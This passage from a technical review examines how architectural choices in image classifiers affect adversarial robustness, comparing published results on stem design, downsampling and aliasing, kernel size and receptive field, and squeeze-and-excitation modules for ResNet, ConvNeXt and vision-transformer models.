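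Extra compute is still a weak explanation for the trend. Keeping the finer grid throughout the network quadrupled the compute in *RobArch* and did no better than postponed downsampling. A finer stem output also did little by itself. Between the 4×4 and 2×2 patchify stems, which both have zero overlap, the output grew from 56×56 to 112×112 but the gain was only 0.23 points, well within the noise.

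Comparing the three stems with a stride of 2 is more informative. PGD accuracy was 31.91% with a 2×2 kernel, 32.83% with a 4×4 kernel, and 33.08% with a 7×7 kernel and postponed downsampling. If the first block halves the grid in all three networks, they differ mainly in kernel size. The 0.92-point gain from 2×2 to 4×4 is probably real, but the further 0.25-point gain with the 7×7 kernel could be chance. This supports the view that overlap helps, rather than resolution.

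Overlap and kernel size can't be separated at a fixed stride, because a wider kernel always overlaps more. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues attributed the weaker result of 2×2 patches to their small receptive field, the region of the image that one output value depends on. Seven months later, in *Robust Principles*, they emphasised overlap, but the same scores fit both explanations. A 9×9 kernel in the original max-pooling stem raised PGD accuracy by 0.76 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.34, while networks with 3×3 and 5×5 stem kernels collapsed under Fast-AT.

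The original ResNet-50 did worse than patches even though its stem convolution has a stride of 2 and covers each pixel twelve times. The small stride and the overlap should both help, but the max-pooling layer appears to cancel that advantage.

### Stem width

Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels raised PGD accuracy by 1.47 points, and narrowing it to 32 channels lowered accuracy by 0.86 points. The loss must have some cause other than the smaller number of parameters, which is the explanation Peng and colleagues give. Narrowing the stem reduced the parameter count by less than 0.1%, from 25.56 million to 25.54 million. By comparison, ResNet-101 has about 19 million more parameters than ResNet-50 and scored 3.47 points higher under the same recipe.

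Compute increases slightly more. The 32 additional channels add 59 million multiply-adds in the stem convolution and 32 million in the first block, or about 2% of the total. This increase also seems small for a gain of 1.47 points.

One possible cause is the amount of information that can pass through the stem. An ImageNet picture contains 224×224×3 = 150,528 values. After max-pooling, the 64-channel stem outputs 200,704 values and the 96-channel stem 301,056, but the 32-channel stem outputs only 100,352, fewer than the image contains. Peng and colleagues did not test this idea. It is at best part of the answer, because the 4×4 patchify stem outputs as many values as the original stem but is more robust.

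At 8/255, however, the 32-channel network scored 13.25%, 0.63 points above the baseline. Training ResNet-50 on larger perturbations has a similar effect. Raising its Fast-AT budget from 5/255 to 7.5/255 lowered its accuracy at 4/255 but increased it at 8/255, from 12.61% to 13.87%. The narrow stem may have lowered accuracy under weak attacks and raised it under strong ones, rather than making the network less robust overall.

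Measured separately, the gains from width and postponed downsampling add up to 3.96 points, but the two changes together added only 1.03 points to a ResNet-50 whose depth and width Peng and colleagues had already adjusted.

### Swapping the stem in ConvNeXt and vision transformers

All these results come from ResNet-50 and Fast-AT. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tested stems in newer networks and with stronger training. It used ConvNeXt, whose normal stem cuts the image into 4×4-pixel patches, and vision transformers (ViTs), which cut it into 16×16-pixel patches and relate them through attention instead of convolution. It also included an isotropic ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions but, like a ViT, starts from 16×16-pixel patches and keeps the same grid throughout.

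The convolutional stem for ConvNeXt has two 3×3 convolutions, each with a stride of 2. The stems for the other two families have four. Each convolution is followed by normalisation and a smooth activation. Each new stem's output has the same resolution as that of the patchify stem it replaces, so the rest of the network does the same amount of computation. In ConvNeXt-T, a small version with 28.6 million parameters, the swap adds 0.1% to the parameters and 2.9% to the compute. In ViT-S, it adds 3.3% to the parameters and 8.1% to the compute.

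Singh and colleagues trained networks against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255 with two attack steps per image, then measured AutoAttack accuracy on 5,000 images. They also attacked the networks under two norms not used in training, with budgets of 2 in $\ell_2$ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) and 75 in $\ell_1$ (the sum of absolute pixel changes).

In the table, the basic recipe starts from random weights, uses random cropping as its only data augmentation, and runs for 50 passes over the data. The strong recipe starts from a network already trained on clean images and adds heavy data augmentation. Arrows run from the patchify stem to the convolutional stem.

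| Network | Recipe and passes | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$, unseen | $\ell_1$, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Basic, 50 | 64.0 → 64.2% | 37.1 → 37.6% | 28.9 → 40.2% | 8.8 → 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Strong, 300 | 72.4 → 72.7% | 48.6 → 49.5% | 38.0 → 48.4% | 14.9 → 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Basic, 50 | 60.5 → 62.1% | 31.7 → 33.5% | 20.8 → 40.0% | 4.0 → 23.8% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Strong, 300 | 69.0 → 70.2% | 44.2 → 45.9% | 36.6 → 49.2% | 14.9 → 27.9% |
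| ViT-S | Basic, 50 | 61.5 → 62.8% | 31.8 → 34.4% | 35.5 → 39.2% | 15.1 → 20.4% |
| ViT-S | Strong, 300 | 69.2 → 72.5% | 44.0 → 48.1% | 37.5 → 50.4% | 15.1 → 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Strong, 50 | 74.1 → 74.1% | 52.3 → 52.4% | 43.8 → 50.9% | 19.5 → 25.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Strong, 50 | 75.6 → 75.3% | 54.3 → 54.4% | 48.5 → 50.1% | 23.7 → 24.8% |
| ViT-M | Strong, 50 | 71.7 → 72.4% | 47.2 → 48.8% | 49.0 → 50.6% | 29.2 → 28.1% |
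| ViT-B | Strong, 50 | 73.3 → 74.4% | 50.0 → 52.6% | 52.1 → 54.4% | 33.1 → 31.2% |

The convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt's accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training by less than one point at every size in the table, and by almost nothing in the two larger versions. The differences are all positive, but with 5,000 test images, none is distinguishable from chance by itself. The ViTs gained between 1.6 and 4.1 points. A ViT's patchify stem reduces each side of the image by a factor of 16 in one step, compared with 4 in ConvNeXt, so a gradual stem has more to improve.

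Robustness to the unseen attacks rose much more, by about ten points for ConvNeXt-T under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ with either recipe in the table. But when Singh and colleagues used an intermediate recipe, starting from clean-trained weights and keeping the basic augmentation, both versions of ConvNeXt-T scored 42.4% under $\ell_2$. Adding heavy augmentation lowered the patchify version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional one to 47.8%. The benefit also shrank to 1.6 points in ConvNeXt-B, and the convolutional stem reduced $\ell_1$ accuracy in ViT-M and ViT-B.

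Singh and colleagues also varied the stem design, which separates some of the properties that the full swap combines. In ConvNeXt-T, replacing the 4×4 patches with a 7×7 convolution at the same stride of 4 added overlap without changing the output grid, and $\ell_\infty$ accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 46.6%. Splitting the reduction between a 7×7 and a 3×3 convolution, each with a stride of 2, gave 47.6%. The new stems started from random weights while the rest of the network started from clean-trained weights, so they were at a disadvantage against the patchify stem, which was fully pretrained. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that overlap alone improves robustness.

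In the two-layer stems, shrinking the first kernel from 7×7 to 5×5 and 3×3 raised accuracy against unseen $\ell_2$ attacks from 38.8% to 44.2% and 47.8%, while $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell from 47.6% to 46.2%. The difference between the 5×5 and 3×3 versions became negligible after both were properly pretrained on clean images. The preference for a 7×7 stem kernel in *RobArch* thus does not extend to ConvNeXt under multi-step training.

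The ViT-S experiments test the pace of downsampling and the width of the stem separately. The stem with four stride-2 layers reached 43.3% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, compared with 39.2% for patches. Accuracy was 40.4% when the first layer had a stride of 4 and the channel counts stayed the same, and 41.1% when the second and third layers of the original stem were narrower. Gradual downsampling and a wide stem each appear to add two to three points here, the same direction as in the ResNet-50 results. Under $\ell_1$, however, both changes raised accuracy, from 27.0% to 32.6% with the early stride of 4 and to 28.3% with the narrower layers.

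Singh and colleagues also made the reverse swap, replacing the convolutional stem of InternImage, a convolutional network, with a patch stem. Its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy stayed at 47.0%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points under $\ell_2$ and 1.4 under $\ell_1$, far less than the differences in the small ConvNeXt and ViT models.

### Halving the grid later in the network

A network can also lose resolution too quickly after the stem. Adding a fifth stage to ResNet-50 shrinks its final 7×7 grid to 4×4, and adding a sixth shrinks it to 2×2. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues compared networks with four, five and six stages. PGD accuracy was between 28.80% and 33.33% for the four-stage networks, between 25.98% and 29.88% for the five networks with five stages, and 20.00% for the one network with six.

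These networks differ in their number of blocks as well as their number of halvings. Late stages have many channels and use up the parameter budget quickly, so a network with more stages has room for fewer blocks. The six-stage network has six blocks, one per stage, compared with sixteen in ResNet-50, and still exceeds the budget at 27.39 million parameters.

Networks with equal numbers of blocks allow a better comparison. One five-stage network has sixteen blocks, like ResNet-50, arranged 3, 4, 6, 2 and 1. It scored 29.88%, 0.55 points below ResNet-50, although it has 4.2 million more parameters. Two five-stage networks with fourteen blocks scored 28.23% and 28.40%, while a four-stage network with fourteen blocks scored 30.08%. These comparisons suggest that a fifth stage lowers the score by between half a point and two points, although the arrangement of the blocks also differs. The six-stage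 network probably scored lower than ResNet-50 mostly because it has fewer blocks.

Removing a stage brings no clear benefit either. The best three-stage network, which ends on a 14×14 grid, scored 33.24%, and the best four-stage network scored 33.33%. The three-stage network used 41 blocks and about 9.4 billion multiply-adds, compared with 27 blocks and 6.5 billion for the four-stage network.

### Aliasing as an explanation

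The method of downsampling might matter for robustness because downsampling can cause aliasing. For example, if a row of features alternates between +1 and −1, a layer that keeps every second value turns it into a row of identical numbers, so a very fine pattern now looks like a uniform area. Aliasing occurs whenever a signal contains frequencies above half the new sampling rate, a threshold known as the Nyquist frequency. An attacker could exploit it by adding fine noise that the network then mistakes for a large-scale feature.

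*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier finding that adversarially robust networks show less aliasing in their downsampling layers than other networks. This correlation could arise because adversarial training itself reduces aliasing. To test whether reducing aliasing makes networks more robust, Grabinski and colleagues designed a downsampling layer that eliminates it.

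FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling first applies a discrete Fourier transform, which expresses a feature map as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It discards every frequency that the smaller grid cannot represent, then transforms the rest back. For a feature map $f$ of height $M$ and width $N$,

$$f_{d} = \mathrm{DFT}^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{crop}_{\frac{M}{2}\times\frac{N}{2}}\big(\mathrm{DFT}(f)\big)\Big),$$

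where the crop keeps the lowest frequencies. Earlier methods blur the feature map before downsampling, which weakens the high frequencies but never removes them completely. FLC pooling has no settings to tune.

Without adversarial training, the anti-aliasing layer raised a small residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 7.15% to 10.00%, under a weak PGD attack of 1/255. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that removing aliasing is not enough by itself to make a network robust.

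The large effects appeared in single-step adversarial training at 8/255. After 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had collapsed to 0.00% AutoAttack accuracy. The best of three earlier anti-aliasing layers reached 5.92%, and FLC pooling reached 36.69%. With WRN-28-10, the ordinary network scored 0.09%, stopping training before the collapse gave 28.54%, and FLC pooling reached 38.37%. Aliasing also increased when catastrophic overfitting set in.

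These gains mostly reflect protection from collapse. The FLC version of the small network scored 38.41% under PGD, whereas Wong and colleagues' six-minute recipe had reached 45% with ordinary downsampling. On CIFAR-100, where none of the networks collapsed, FLC pooling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.13% to 15.40%, so it may have some benefit beyond preventing collapse. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset of similar images, the FLC network scored 49.61% under AutoAttack but 36.28% under PGD, even though AutoAttack should be the harder test. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack's settings suit the CIFAR datasets better, and the reversal makes the CINIC-10 scores difficult to trust.

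On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling reached 27.29% robust accuracy at 4/255 after 150 passes over the data. The comparison network, from Wong and colleagues, reached 26.24% with a recipe that takes only 15 passes. The comparison is therefore not controlled, and the longer training could account for the one-point difference.

Later experiments also suggest that aliasing does not explain every case of catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), the researchers removed high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images before single-step training. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, no amount of filtering seemed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The researchers also repeated experiments by Grabinski and colleagues, and concluded that the features responsible do not always come from high frequencies or aliasing.

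For networks that do not collapse, anti-aliasing may matter more against $\ell_2$ attacks than against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) combines robust training with common layers modified to reduce aliasing. This did better than robust training alone under $\ell_2$ attacks, with little or no loss under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The convolutional stem in ConvNeXt produced a similar pattern, with a large $\ell_2$ gain and a small $\ell_\infty$ gain. Less aliasing in the stem could be the reason, but Singh and colleagues leave the cause as an open question.

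The aliasing account is a weaker explanation for the 2.49-point gain in PGD accuracy from postponed downsampling. This change replaces max-pooling with a strided block whose skip connection typically uses a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2. That convolution skips three of every four grid positions without smoothing across neighbouring ones, so it does not reduce aliasing.

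## Kernel size and receptive field

Larger kernels in the residual blocks make ResNet-50 more robust but also much larger. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues raised the network's PGD accuracy on ImageNet from 30.43% to 32.77% with 5×5 kernels and to 34.67% with 7×7 kernels. The 7×7 version has three times as many parameters as the original, and deeper or wider networks of similar size do about as well or better.

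### Kernel size, receptive field and parameter count

Kernel size belongs to a single convolution, whereas the receptive field of a feature depends on every layer up to it. If layer $l$ has kernel size $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, the receptive field after the last layer has width

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i .$$

In the common version of ResNet-50, where the 3×3 convolutions halve the resolution, the receptive field of the last features is 427 pixels wide, although the image is only 224 pixels wide. With 5×5 kernels in the blocks it would be 843 pixels, and with 7×7 kernels 1,259. The last features can therefore depend on nearly the whole image even with small kernels. Larger kernels widen the receptive fields of earlier layers and give distant pixels more influence.

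Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, measured the effective receptive field, the area of the image that contributes substantially to a feature. In theory, its width grows in proportion to $K\sqrt{L}$, where $K$ is the kernel size and $L$ the number of layers, so enlarging the kernels widens it faster than adding layers. On images 1,024 pixels wide, 99% of the contributions to a central feature came from 22.4% of the image area in ResNet-101 and 34.4% in the deeper ResNet-152. In their own network, RepLKNet-31, which has kernels of up to 31×31, the same share of contributions came from 98.6% of the image area.

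An ordinary convolution has $k^2$ weights for every pair of input and output channels, so going from 3×3 to 7×7 multiplies the number of weights by 49/9, or about 5.4. The sixteen 3×3 convolutions in ResNet-50 hold 11.3 million of its 25.56 million parameters. Enlarging them to 7×7 adds 50.3 million, which gives the total of 75.86 million that Peng and colleagues list.

A depthwise convolution applies one $k \times k$ kernel to each channel, and separate 1×1 convolutions mix the channels. With 384 channels, moving from 3×3 to 7×7 kernels increases the number of weights in a depthwise convolution from 3,456 to 18,816, compared with an increase from 1.33 million to 7.23 million in an ordinary convolution.

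Dilation leaves gaps between the points a kernel reads, which widens its window without adding weights. A 3×3 kernel with a dilation factor of 2 spans five grid positions along each side, like a 5×5 kernel, and with a factor of 3 it spans seven. The table compares the five versions of ResNet-50 after Fast-AT.

| Convolution inside the block | Span | Weights per channel pair | Parameters | Clean | PGD 4/255 |
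|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 (ResNet-50) | 3 | 9 | 25.56M | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 5×5 | 5 | 25 | 45.68M | 56.73% | 32.77% |
| 7×7 | 7 | 49 | 75.86M | 59.70% | 34.67% |
| 3×3, dilation 2 | 5 | 9 | 25.56M | 52.98% | 28.38% |
| 3×3, dilation 3 | 7 | 9 | 25.56M | 52.10% | 27.97% |

The ordinary kernels score 4.39 and 6.70 points higher than dilated kernels with the same span, and therefore the same receptive field. A wider receptive field alone does not produce the gain from large kernels.

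### Large kernels against deeper and wider networks

Peng and colleagues' comparison of published architectures includes larger relatives of ResNet-50 trained with the same Fast-AT recipe. These can substitute for a control the study lacks, a ResNet-50 with 5×5 or 7×7 kernels that is narrowed to stay within 26 million parameters. In the next table, the compute figures for ResNet-101 and WRN-50-2 come from Singh and colleagues, and the others are calculated from the layer sizes.

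| Network | Parameters | Compute (billion multiply-adds) | Clean | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with 5×5 kernels | 46M | 7.4 | 56.73% | 44.55% | 32.77% | 14.62% |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 7.9 | 58.04% | 45.72% | 33.90% | 15.93% |
| ResNet-50 with 7×7 kernels | 76M | 12.3 | 59.70% | 47.28% | 34.67% | 14.99% |
| ResNet-152 | 60M | 11.6 | 61.55% | 48.50% | 35.85% | 15.87% |
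| WRN-50-2 | 69M | 11.4 | 60.66% | 46.99% | 34.10% | 15.37% |

ResNet-101 is close to the 5×5 network in both parameters and compute, and scores 1.13 points higher at 4/255. ResNet-152 scores 1.18 points higher than the 7×7 network with 16 million fewer parameters. WRN-50-2 uses its extra parameters for width. The 7×7 network scores 0.57 points higher than WRN-50-2 at 4/255, but 0.38 lower at 8/255 and 0.96 lower on clean images. Each network was trained only once, so these two are close to tied.

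Larger kernels added no measurable robustness beyond what the same parameters and compute would have added elsewhere, and they added less than extra depth. Even rearranging the blocks did at least as well as using 5×5 kernels. The best of the 36 arrangements, a ResNet-50 with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage, reached 33.33% with 20 million fewer parameters.

The gains also resemble those from added capacity. Going from 5×5 to 7×7 kernels raised accuracy by 2.97 points on clean images, 2.73 at 2/255, 1.90 at 4/255 and 0.37 at 8/255. Going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, which adds only depth, changed the same four scores by 3.51, 2.78, 1.95 and −0.06 points.

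Peng and colleagues compared networks of more similar size when they enlarged RobArch-S, their finished 26-million-parameter network. Three candidates had about 46 million parameters. PGD accuracy rose from 39.88% in RobArch-S to 41.00% in the candidate with 5×5 kernels, 41.43% in the wider one and 42.06% in the deeper one. The 0.43-point gap between larger kernels and greater width could be noise, but the 1.06-point gap between larger kernels and greater depth is probably real.

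Peng and colleagues then put 7×7 kernels into the deeper network. This increased its parameters from 46 to 104 million, but PGD accuracy fell from 42.06% to 40.70% and clean accuracy from 64.40% to 64.08%. Using the same number of parameters to widen the network instead raised PGD accuracy to 43.81%. They still list kernel size among the changes that contribute to robustness in larger networks, which fits their result at 46 million parameters but not the one at 104 million.

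The drop may have occurred because large kernels are harder to train. In ordinary training, Ding and colleagues tested 13×13 kernels in MobileNetV2, a small network built on depthwise convolutions. Training a 3×3 convolution in parallel with each large one and merging the two afterwards raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.53% to 73.24%. The RobArch networks had no parallel small kernels and were trained for only 15 passes over the data under Fast-AT.

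### Does a larger receptive field help the attacker?

Peng and colleagues proposed that a larger receptive field helps the attacker by enlarging the area from which a perturbation can influence a feature. On this account, dilation lowers robustness because it widens the field without adding capacity, while large kernels do better only because their extra parameters outweigh the harm from the wider field. However, they attributed the weaker result of 2×2 patches in the stem to a receptive field that was too small.

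The hypothesis makes sense for patch attacks, where the attacker can change the pixels in one small area arbitrarily. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses small receptive fields as a defence because they limit a patch to only a few of the network's features. One network it discusses, BagNet-17, replaces enough of ResNet-50's 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels that each feature depends on only 17×17 pixels. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every pixel, so the perturbation reaches every feature, however small its receptive field.

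The attacker's influence on a single filter also does not depend on how far apart its weights are. If each input to a filter with weights $w$ can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the output is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

Dilation moves the inputs apart but leaves this sum unchanged for the same weights. A 7×7 kernel has more terms in the sum, which could give the attacker more influence. But dilation did harm and large kernels did not, so this does not appear to be the main effect. The formula covers only one layer, and training can change the weights.

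The accuracy figures give little evidence that the attack was more effective against the dilated networks. Clean accuracy fell by 3.11 points at dilation 2 and 3.99 at dilation 3, while PGD accuracy fell by 2.05 and 2.46. As a share of clean accuracy, PGD accuracy was 54.3% for ResNet-50, 53.6% for dilation 2 and 53.7% for dilation 3, so the attack succeeded about equally often on the images that each network classified correctly without it.

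This ratio is not conclusive, because a stronger attacker during training can lower clean accuracy too. For example, training ResNet-50 with a budget of 7.5/255 lowered its clean accuracy to 49.80% but left the ratio at 54.1%. That network became more robust at 8/255, while the dilated networks became less robust there, dropping from 12.61% to 11.79% and 11.05%.

A simpler explanation is that dilation damages the features. With a dilation of 2, a convolution centred on an even column reads only even columns. The 1×1 convolutions and skip connections do not mix neighbouring positions, so if every 3×3 convolution in a stage has a dilation of 2, the stage splits into four interleaved grids that exchange no information. A dilation of 3 produces nine such grids. A convolution with a dilation of 2 and a stride of 2 also skips three of every four input positions. These losses would lower both clean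 and robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues report that large kernels also outperform small kernels with high dilation in ordinary, non-adversarial training.

Other comparisons of receptive fields also fail to support the hypothesis. By the $K\sqrt{L}$ rule, 7×7 kernels should make ResNet-50's effective receptive field about 2.3 times as wide, and the extra depth of ResNet-152 should make it about 1.8 times as wide. ResNet-152 is more robust than ResNet-50, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 7×7 network is not more robust at 4/255 than WRN-50-2, which has the same kernel size and depth as ResNet-50 and so should have a much narrower field than the 7×7 network.

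Singh and colleagues trained vision transformers and isotropic ConvNeXts, which allow a more direct comparison because attention lets every layer use the whole image, while depthwise convolutions have a limited window. The small versions, with about 22 million parameters each, differed in AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.2 points under either recipe when they had patchify stems. With convolutional stems and the strong recipe, the transformer led by 2.2 points. A global receptive field did not make these networks easier to attack, although attention and convolution also differ in other ways.

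Evidence from rain removal, a different task, points against the hypothesis. The network JORDER-E processes an image through three parallel paths with dilation factors of 1, 2 and 3. *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that, on one dataset, removing the path with the largest factor lowered the output's structural similarity to the rain-free image from 0.338 to 0.272 under attack, but raised it slightly without an attack. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. Removing the path also reduced the number of weights, so lower capacity may explain part of the drop.

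Some networks with small receptive fields may be robust because their feature maps are larger, rather than because of the small receptive fields themselves. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) found that larger feature maps improve resistance to perturbations, and noted that enlarging them shrinks the receptive field. This cannot explain the dilation results if padding keeps the feature maps the same size, as it usually does.

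### Kernel size on small images

Huang and colleagues compared 64 wide residual networks on small images, with kernel sizes from 3 to 9 set separately for each stage. They found that larger kernels did not necessarily improve robustness, even with the extra parameters. Nearly all the weights in a standard wide residual network are in 3×3 convolutions, so using 9×9 kernels throughout would increase WRN-28-10 from 36.5 million parameters to about 326 million.

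To test whether low resolution was why larger kernels had helped little, Huang and colleagues enlarged the images to 64×64, 96×96 and 128×128 and used one kernel size throughout the network. Larger kernels began to help noticeably at 128×128, especially on Tiny-ImageNet, which is consistent with the gains on ImageNet at 224×224. But enlarging an image adds no detail, and a 3×3 kernel then covers a smaller part of each object, so the larger kernels may only have restored the coverage lost by enlarging. Robust accuracy was consistently lower on the enlarged images than on smaller ones, and Huang and colleagues kept 3×3 as their preferred size.

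### Large depthwise kernels

Depthwise convolutions allow a much cleaner test, because enlarging their kernels adds few parameters. Ding and colleagues ran this test on RepLKNet with ordinary training. Moving from 3×3 to 7×7 kernels throughout the network raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.11% to 82.73% and the parameter count from 71.8 to 72.2 million. Kernels of 13×13 gave 83.02%, and kernels of up to 31×31 gave 83.07% with 79.3 million parameters. Larger kernels can therefore improve clean accuracy at nearly constant network size, but ImageNet accuracy barely rose beyond 13×13. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues trained a depthwise version of ResNet-50 adversarially, but kept its kernels at 3×3.

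*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports that attacks succeed less often against RepLKNet than against typical small-kernel networks and vision transformers. The networks had standard rather than adversarial training, and one of the tests used a PGD budget of only 0.006 (about 1.5/255). The results are evidence against the idea that a large receptive field always helps the attacker, but they do not show how kernel size affects a network after adversarial training.

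ConvNeXt, which uses 7×7 depthwise kernels, is the main large-kernel network with adversarial training results. These kernels account for about 325,000 of ConvNeXt-T's 28.6 million parameters, so shrinking them to 3×3 would remove less than 1% of the total. Singh and colleagues list an earlier ConvNeXt-T at 44.40% AutoAttack accuracy and RobArch-S, which has 3×3 kernels and 26.1 million parameters, at 44.12%. Both were adversarially trained for 110 epochs, with one attack step for ConvNeXt-T and three for RobArch-S. Singh and colleagues' own training recipe raised the same ConvNeXt-T design to 48.60%, a gain of 4.20 points, compared with the 0.28-point gap between the two architectures. ConvNeXt also differs from ResNet-50 in its stem, normalisation, activation and block shape, so the effect of its kernels cannot be isolated from its scores.

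More recent work uses ConvNeXt but doesn't resolve this. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101 as its two convolutional examples of high-performing adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared robustly pretrained networks after further adversarial training. ConvNeXt-T ranked above ResNet-50 when that training used TRADES (26th versus 45th), but below it with the standard adversarial loss (40th versus 36th).

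## Squeeze-and-excitation and other attention modules

A squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module rescales each channel of a feature map by a factor computed from the whole map. Two teams tested it under adversarial training and got opposite results. Peng and colleagues found that SE raised PGD accuracy by 2.05 points in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered PGD accuracy by 0.62 points in a large residual network on CIFAR-10, but that adding a skip connection around the module produced a gain instead. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how narrow the module's hidden layer was, but their own CIFAR-10 results only partly support this explanation.

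### How the module works and what it costs

Suppose a feature map $x$ has $C$ channels on a grid of $H \times W$ positions. The module first averages each channel over the grid, the "squeeze":

$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} x_c(i,j).$$

It then passes the $C$ averages through two small layers, the "excitation":

$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big).$$

$W_1$ reduces the $C$ averages to $C/r$ hidden values, where $r$ is the reduction ratio, and $W_2$ expands them to $C$ values again. The sigmoid $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns each of these into a gate between 0 and 1. The module multiplies every value in channel $c$ by that channel's gate $s_c$, giving $s_c x_c$. Researchers call such modules attention because the network computes the gates from each image instead of fixing them during training.

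The two layers have $2C^2/r$ weights, plus a few biases. With 512 channels and $r = 16$, they have 32,768 weights, compared with 2.36 million in a 3×3 convolution of the same width. In ordinary training, adding these layers clearly improves accuracy. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) introduced the module, which was the basis of the winning entry in that year's ImageNet competition. The entry's top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the five highest-scoring ones, was 2.251%, about a quarter lower than the previous winner's.

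The gates could be a weakness under attack. If a perturbation pushes a channel in the same direction at every position, the channel's average shifts by the full amount of the push. The shifted averages change the gates, and each gate rescales a whole channel.

### Plain and residual SE on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues added SE to a 265-million-parameter network with bottleneck blocks and trained it with TRADES. They tried the standard position, at the end of the block's convolutions, and three alternatives from the original SE work. They also designed residual SE, which adds the module's input to its output. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under two attacks, 20-step PGD and 40-step CW, each with a budget of 8/255.

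| Module | Parameters | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 265M | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| Plain SE, standard position | 296M | 84.56% | 56.87% | 54.52% |
| Plain SE after the 3×3 convolution | 273M | 85.26% | 57.10% | 54.77% |
| Plain SE on the block's skip connection | 293M | 85.20% | 57.04% | 54.94% |
| Plain SE before the block's convolutions | 293M | 85.81% | 57.31% | 55.32% |
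| Residual SE, $r = 16$ | 296M | 85.75% | 57.86% | 55.95% |
| Residual SE, $r = 32$ | 281M | 85.22% | 57.98% | 55.54% |
| Residual SE, $r = 64$ | 273M | 85.61% | 57.77% | 56.05% |

The PGD accuracy of the network without SE had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across runs. If each score is an average of three runs with a similar spread, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.17 points from variation between seeds. SE in the standard position lowered PGD accuracy by 0.62 points, well beyond that error. SE before the convolutions lowered it by 0.18 points, about one standard error, and did slightly better than the baseline under CW. None of the four plain versions improved PGD accuracy, but the results don't show that every position is harmful.

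The cleanest comparison in the table is between plain and residual SE at $r = 16$, which differ only in residual SE's extra skip connection. Both networks have 296 million parameters and almost identical compute. The skip connection raised accuracy by 0.99 points under PGD, 1.43 under CW and 1.19 on clean images. Huang and colleagues also found that residual SE improved basic and bottleneck blocks across a range of network sizes.

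### What the extra skip connection changes

In residual SE, the output of channel $c$ is $x_c + s_c x_c = (1+s_c)\,x_c$, so the module multiplies each channel by a factor between 1 and 2. It therefore cannot remove a channel or scale one more than twice as strongly as another. If two channels have gates of 0.1 and 0.9, plain SE scales the second nine times as strongly as the first. With the skip connection, the factors are 1.1 and 1.9, a ratio of about 1.7.

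Huang and colleagues proposed that plain SE suppresses or amplifies channels too much during adversarial training, and that the skip connection acts as a regulariser. The algebra is consistent with this, because the skip connection mostly limits what the module can do. Plain SE can also keep its largest gate within twice its smallest, by learning gates between 0.5 and 1.

It also makes the channel factors less sensitive to changes in the averages. Let $u$ be the value that enters the sigmoid for one channel. The proportional change in that channel's factor, per unit change in $u$, is

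$$\frac{d \ln s}{du} = 1-s \quad \text{for plain SE}, \qquad \frac{d \ln (1+s)}{du} = \frac{s(1-s)}{1+s} \quad \text{for residual SE}.$$

The value for plain SE approaches 1 when the gate is nearly closed, while the value for residual SE never exceeds 0.172. For example, an attack that moves a gate from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the channel under plain SE but increases it by 9% under residual SE.

The accuracy figures don't suggest that attackers exploited the gates, however. PGD accuracy was 67.3% of clean accuracy both without SE and with plain SE, so the attack succeeded equally often on the images that each network classified correctly. Plain SE made the network a little less accurate overall. As with dilation, the ratio isn't conclusive.

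The skip connection also changes the size of the signal early in training. The gates start close to 0.5, so plain SE roughly halves the output of the convolutions, while residual SE multiplies it by about 1.5. Doubling the gates in plain SE would separate the effect of this initial scaling from the effect of keeping the factors away from zero, because the factors would start near 1 but could still fall to zero.

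### The gain on ImageNet

In *Robust Principles*, adding plain SE after the 3×3 convolution raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with Fast-AT by 1.78 points, to 57.83%, and its PGD accuracy at 4/255 by 2.05 points, to 32.64%. PGD accuracy rose by 2.28 points at 2/255 and by 1.39 points at 8/255.

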